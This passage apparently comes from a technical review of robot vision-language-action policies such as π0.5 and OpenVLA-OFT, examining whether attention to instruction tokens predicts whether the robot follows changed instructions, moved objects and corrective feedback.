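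A goal-swap effect measured on recorded frames, such as the transmission ratio, can also overstate how well a policy follows its goal in closed loop. The ratio recovered to 0.45 by step 60 for π0.5 and stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 through the approach and grasp for π0. But π0.5 failed in all 520 trials where the instruction changed at step 20 or later, and π0 succeeded in only one of 560 trials where it changed at step 15 or later. A partial response in the right direction apparently isn't enough to pull the arm away from the first bowl.

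Li and colleagues conclude that the instruction loses its influence somewhere downstream of attention. Their measurement can't quite establish this, because total attention can stay constant while attention shifts between heads or words. However, *DERAIL* (2026), another study of instructions that change midway, offers some support from activations inside π0.5. It gives the policy the same observation and noise with four different instructions, and measures how far apart the resulting activations are. Between steps 10 and 25 of a reach for a wine bottle, this separation fell by only 5% at the object words in the backbone's output. In the action expert, the part of the network that produces the action, it fell by 84% at the first denoising step and 81% at the last. By step 25, the backbone still distinguished the four tasks, but the distinction had much less effect on the action expert. These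 figures come from a single trajectory, though a second one showed a similar pattern.

### Why imitation permits this

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to demonstrations in which the instruction stays the same throughout. They prove that a policy that stops using the user's instruction once the state reveals the task can have the same training loss as one that continues to use it.

Suppose an arm is halfway to the soup. It should continue with an action of +1 if the user wants the soup, and turn back with an action of −1 if the user wants the salad dressing. One policy does this, and another outputs +1 for both requests. The demonstrations pair this state only with the soup, so both policies have zero loss, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. A single demonstration of turning back would distinguish them, because the second policy would have a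 squared error of 4 on it.

The proof shows that training permits a policy to ignore its instruction, but not that training produces such a policy. To argue that it does, Li and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest cue that works. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a sharp boundary, whereas real states reveal the task gradually.

The proof doesn't involve attention, but it suggests why attention to the instruction might stay steady. The same weights process every step of an episode, and the policy needs the instruction at the start, when either bowl could be the target. The training loss doesn't penalize attending to the instruction later, as long as the rest of the network doesn't use the information this attention brings in.

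If the data are the cause, demonstrations with changed instructions should fix the problem. Li and colleagues generated 596 episodes in simulation, 477 of which included a change of instruction. A scripted controller moved the arm close to the new bowl, and π0.5 finished the task from there. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on these episodes with ordinary imitation learning. In trials where the instruction changed after the point at which the policy normally stopped responding but before the grasp, success rose from 1.2% to 87.5%.

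### Boosting attention to the instruction

Li and colleagues also tried increasing the attention directly, by adding a constant β to the scores between the action tokens and the new instruction before the softmax. This multiplies the odds of attending to the instruction by e^β. If a head gave the instruction 10% of its attention, β = 2 would raise this to 45% and β = 5 to 94%.

They ran 80 trials with each method, changing the instruction between steps 12 and 42.

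| Method | Completed the new task | Completed the old task | Completed neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the instruction only | 1.2% | 66.2% | 32.5% |
| Also discard actions already queued | 3.8% | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| Boost attention, β = 2 | 3.8% | 68.8% | 27.5% |
| Boost attention, β = 5 | 5.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Discarding the queued actions worked as well as the weaker boost, and the stronger boost gained only one more success in 80 trials. With the stronger boost, the robot completed the old task less often, but it then mostly completed neither task. With so much attention on the instruction, the action tokens may have attended too little to the scene.

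Amplifying the difference between the actions under the new and old instructions helped more, and 11.2% of trials succeeded. Nearly all the successes came at step 12, soon after the policy normally stops responding. At each later step, at most 1 of 20 trials succeeded.

Another of their experiments shows how little an attention map can reveal about what a policy depends on. They added a token to π0.5 and trained its attention to point at the named bowl. In one version, the instruction could reach the action only through this token. In another, the action expert could also read the words. In both versions, the token's strongest attention fell on the named bowl at all 100 moments tested. Hiding the token reduced success after a changed instruction from 95.0% to zero in the first version. In the second, success was still 93.8% with the token switched off, so only the first policy needed it.

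Accurate pointing didn't guarantee better behavior either. On the same training data, the version of π0.5 that depended on the token followed 89.4% of the changes, compared with 87.5% for plain imitation. In π0, the token also pointed at the right bowl every time, but the policy followed 46.2% of the changes, compared with 62.5% for plain imitation.

### Attending to an object and reaching elsewhere

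The instruction can also direct the arm toward both the requested object and the place where that object used to stand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested this on five LIBERO-Object tasks, in which each requested object always stood in one of two places during training. They swapped the requested object with another without changing the instruction, and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the six VLAs they tested, the gripper closed at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. With π0.5, it closed at the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42.

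Next they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three of the policies ignored the request and mostly went to the location used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to where the requested object had stood during training, although a different object was now there. These three policies do use the instruction, but to choose a location learned in training rather than to find the object. This complicates the results of Jiang and colleagues, who counted how often a policy went for the original object after a new request. LIBERO-Object has only two training locations, so some policies that seemed to go for the original object may have been following the new instruction to the requested object's usual location, where the original object now stood.

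Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the policies could still locate the named object. They measured attention from the words of the object's name to the image patches the object covered, divided by the average over the image. For moved objects, this ratio averaged 6.4 in π0.5, but only 0.8 in π0 and 1.2 in π0-FAST. Naming a different object reduced π0.5's ratio to 1.3, so the attention depended on the name and not just on how conspicuous the object was. π0.5 therefore attended to the object in its new position, although its arm usually didn't move there.

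To find out whether this attention affected the action, they blocked two routes from the instruction to the action in separate runs. They blocked the route through the image by stopping image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the direct route by stopping action tokens from attending to it. Each block applies at every layer, head and denoising step, and leaves the other route open. Each row of the table covers 200 episodes with moved objects. The last column gives the median attention from the action tokens to the moved object at the first step, relative to the same episode with nothing blocked.

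| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Closed at the old place | Completed the task | Attention to the moved object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 | 1 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 | 0.54 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 | 1.04 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 | not given |

The count of reaches excludes two tasks in which the moved object was at the other training location, since the arm might have gone there only because it did so in training. The unblocked policy therefore has 29 reaches here instead of about 42, and completed tasks can outnumber reaches.

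Without the route through the image, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so it had been using its ability to locate the object. Without the direct route, it reached the object more than twice as often, so the direct route had been pulling the arm toward the object's old position. Attention to the moved object fell in the first case, as one would hope, but barely changed in the second, even though completed tasks rose from 15 to 81. An attention map of the object would therefore have missed the more useful change. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave similar results.

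Words other than the object's name also contribute to the direct route's influence. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the action tokens' attention to the words that name the object, and to those words alone, the number of reaches only went from 29 to 30. This is probably because π0.5's instruction tokens attend to one another, so the other words also carry information about the object. Measuring attention to the word "soup" could therefore miss much of the effect that the request for soup has on the action.

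In a further experiment on the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues gave the two routes different instructions. They blocked the route through the image and gave the action tokens an instruction for another object. The gripper closed where that object had been in training in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 of 50 when the action tokens received no instruction. In this case, the direct route carried a learned location.

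In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so the block doesn't seem to damage the policy in general. This makes the results for moved objects more convincing. It also means that ordinary LIBERO scores can't reveal the conflict, because finding the object and recalling its usual place lead to the same reach.

### Guiding the two routes separately

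Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a way of steering the robot without retraining it. At each denoising step, they compute the predicted velocity v three times, once normally and once with each route blocked. The differences give the effect of each route:

v_image = v − v(main-camera image tokens can't read object names)
v_direct = v − v(action tokens can't read the instruction)

They then replace v with

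v + 5·v_image − v_direct

Suppose that, in one coordinate, positive values point toward the moved object and the velocity v is −0.2, so the arm is heading for the object's old position. Blocking the route through the image gives −0.3, and blocking the direct route gives 0.1. The effect of the image route is therefore 0.1, and that of the direct route is −0.3. The corrected velocity is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6, toward the object.

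Amplifying the whole instruction, as Fang and colleagues do, can make matters worse here. If the two effects add, the velocity without any instruction is 0, and multiplying the instruction's effect by 1.5 gives −0.3, which points even more strongly toward the old place. Something similar happened with the alphabet soup, where whole-instruction guidance reduced π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 of 50, and the gripper usually closed on the butter now in the soup's old place.

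Separate guidance did much better. Over all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, π0.5 reached the object in 52.6% of episodes with separate guidance, up from 22.0% without it, and succeeded in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights of 5 and 1 using some of the starting states they later used for evaluation, but the effect looks too large for this overlap to explain.

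Attention from the object's name did help predict where the method would work. It distinguished the soup and the butter from other objects, and guidance improved reaching for both. It barely distinguished the BBQ sauce, and guidance didn't help there. This is only three objects, but it suggests that attention can indicate whether a policy can locate an object, even when it poorly predicts whether the arm will move to it.

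### Attention to corrections

A user might also tell a robot how to do a task, for example to move further right before closing the gripper. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections help. They collected failed episodes from five VLAs on simulated pick-and-place tasks and had a vision-language model write a correction for each failure. They then reran every episode from the same starting point in three ways: with a new noise draw and no correction, with the correction added to the instruction, and with an inverted correction, such as "left" for "right".

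They also measured the ratio of attention per correction token to attention per token of the original instruction, where 1 means equal attention.

| Policy | Attention ratio | Success with new noise | Success with correction | Success with inverted correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 0.91 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 0.70 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 0.72 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
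| InstructVLA | 0.41 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| LangForce | 1.03 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Every policy did worse with corrections than when it simply tried again, and none did significantly better with correct corrections than with inverted ones. Park and colleagues infer that a lack of attention doesn't explain the failure, because even LangForce didn't clearly benefit, although its corrections received as much attention per token as the instruction.

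That inference is reasonable, but the table isn't good evidence that attention is unrelated to the effect of a correction. π0 and LangForce had the highest ratios and also the largest advantages for correct over inverted corrections, at 6.0 and 4.8 percentage points. With only five policies and no significant differences, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The ratios also come from different parts of each network. For π0 they average over every position in the backbone, so they don't specifically measure what the action tokens attend to. Park and colleagues caution that attention can't establish how language affects the action.

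The content of the corrections changed the robot's behavior, but usually not in the direction they called for. The five policies together succeeded in 10.2% of reruns with corrections, compared with 19.7% when Park and colleagues added a neutral sentence of similar length that asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. The arm moved further in the specified direction under the correction than under its inverse in only 53.5% of episodes, where chance is about 50%.

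Retraining on descriptions of each part of a movement raised this figure to 84.4%, while retraining on the original instructions left it at 52.7%. The attention ratios come from the policies before this retraining. Measuring them again afterward would better test whether policies that attend more to a correction are more likely to follow it, because the architecture would stay the same while the behavior changed.

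### Attention and success in world action models

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. They studied OpenWAM, a world action model (a robot policy that predicts future video along with its actions). Its image tokens take in the instruction through cross-attention. For each scene, they found the words, such as the target's name, that appeared in one instruction but not in the alternatives, and measured the average attention from image patches to those words.

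Ji and colleagues first checked whether success rates were higher for instructions with more attention on these words. For 24 instructions in 12 scenes, they compared the original model with a version trained on demonstrations in which the same scene required different actions for different instructions. They ran each model 20 times on each instruction. The rank correlation between attention and success was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.21. They stress that the interval is wide and doesn't prove the two are independent. It does make a strong relationship unlikely, at least for attention averaged over every layer and head at the first denoising step.

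Training changed the model's behavior much more than its amount of attention. After 10,000 training updates, the model in this comparison had a success rate of 47.8% on a slightly larger set of scenes, compared with 11.1% for the original, but its attention to the distinguishing words was 1.006 times the original level (95% interval 0.961 to 1.055). After 50,000 updates on a larger dataset, attention fell to 0.789 times the original level, although a linear classifier could identify the target from the model's activations much more accurately than before.

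A different training method had the opposite effect on attention. Ji and colleagues added an objective that rewards the model when a linear layer can pick out the named target from its image tokens. This raised OpenWAM's success on a benchmark of changed instructions from 5.1% to 65.1%, and attention to the distinguishing words rose by a factor of 1.173. That factor is an average of ratios within scenes. The plain average rose only from 11.16% to 11.30%, because attention grew proportionally more in scenes where it had been low. Better instruction-following can therefore come with more attention, less attention or about the same amount.

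### How attention changes when the goal changes

The amount of attention on the instruction can stay the same while its effect on the rest of the network changes. Swapping the goal and measuring how attention moves across the image may therefore be more informative.

*DERAIL* did this with OpenVLA-OFT, using four LIBERO-Goal tasks and the attention from the action positions to the image in the last layer. It measures the change with total variation:

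TV = ½ Σ |p_j − q_j|

where p_j and q_j are the shares of attention on patch j under the two instructions. If the shares on three patches go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the total variation is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the attention has moved.

Swapping the instruction at the start of an episode moved 15.6% of the attention in the main camera's image and 16.2% in the wrist camera's. After 24 steps under the first instruction, the same swaps moved 8.4% and 7.4%, and the shift was smaller than at the start for all 12 pairs of old and new tasks in both views. Over roughly the same period, the policy became worse at following changed instructions. Its success rate fell from 41.1% when the instruction changed at step 10 to 12.2% when it changed at step 25. However, the 12 pairs overlap heavily because they come from one starting state and one trajectory per task.

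Li and colleagues found a similar decline in π0.5 during one run of the two-bowl task. They report the summed change, without the factor of ½, as a share of the attention on the image. This share was 16% at the start, 19% at step 5, 7% at step 20, 6% at step 30 and 13% at step 40. It was lowest at roughly the same steps as the transmission ratio, whereas the total attention to the instruction did not dip there.

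Ji and colleagues' results also favor this kind of measure. They measured total attention to the distinguishing words, and also calculated a score: the logarithm of the ratio of attention from patches of the named object to attention from patches of the alternatives. Averaging this score over the instructions for a scene cancels any fixed preference. If patches of the left cup always attend to the target's name twice as much as patches of the right cup, the score is log 2 when the instruction names the left cup and −log 2 when it names the right cup, which average to zero. A positive average therefore means that attention shifts with the instruction. The average score rose in all four comparisons between trained and original models, including the one where total attention fell.

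The increases were often small. After 10,000 updates, patches of the named object attended to its distinguishing words about 7% more than patches of other objects did, up from 1%. The score did not predict which instructions would succeed (rank correlation −0.02, 95% interval −0.30 to 0.26). The score may be better for comparing versions of a model than for predicting what the robot will do with a particular request.

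Attention maps can also suggest that a model lost an ability during training. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that OpenVLA's maps were diffuse and often highlighted the wrong objects, while those of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, were centered on the correct object. Looking at maps is weak evidence, but Zhang and colleagues' measurements of a related policy, OpenVLA-OFT, agree with it. Attention from an object's name to its patches was 1.50 times the image average, and attention to the same patches was still 1.43 times the average when the instruction named something else. The name made almost no difference, so the first number alone is not good evidence that the policy could locate the object.

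*DERAIL* shows two examples in which OpenVLA-OFT's attention stayed on the gripper and the old target after the instruction changed, and takes this as a sign that attention remains tied to the previous task. But Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's action tokens attend less to an object the farther it is from the gripper. If OpenVLA-OFT behaves similarly, its attention may have stayed on the old target partly because the gripper was next to it.

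There is also no natural baseline for how much attention would move if the goal had no effect. At step 20 of Li and colleagues' example, swapping the instruction still moved almost half as much attention as at the start, while the average transmission ratio had fallen to 0.01. Some of the remaining movement could be a response to the different wording, and testing a paraphrase of the original instruction would help measure how much.

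These results also bear on methods that reweight attention. IGAR, which Zhang and colleagues describe as shifting attention toward instruction tokens, is meant for policies that rely on the scene instead of the instruction. This could help when the instruction still pushes the action in the right direction, but too weakly. It is less promising around step 20 of Li and colleagues' task, where that push has nearly disappeared in π0.5. It could do harm when an object has moved, because in π0.5 the direct route from the instruction to the action pushes the action toward the object's old position. If boosting attention improves a policy, that shows attention can affect the action, but not that the usual amount of attention measures how much the policy uses its goal.

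Measuring how attention changes under a goal swap requires running the policy with both instructions. Those runs also produce both actions, so researchers can compare the actions directly to find out whether the goal affects them. The change in attention is more useful for finding which layers, heads or image regions respond to the new goal. Blocking those parts can then show whether their response affects the action.
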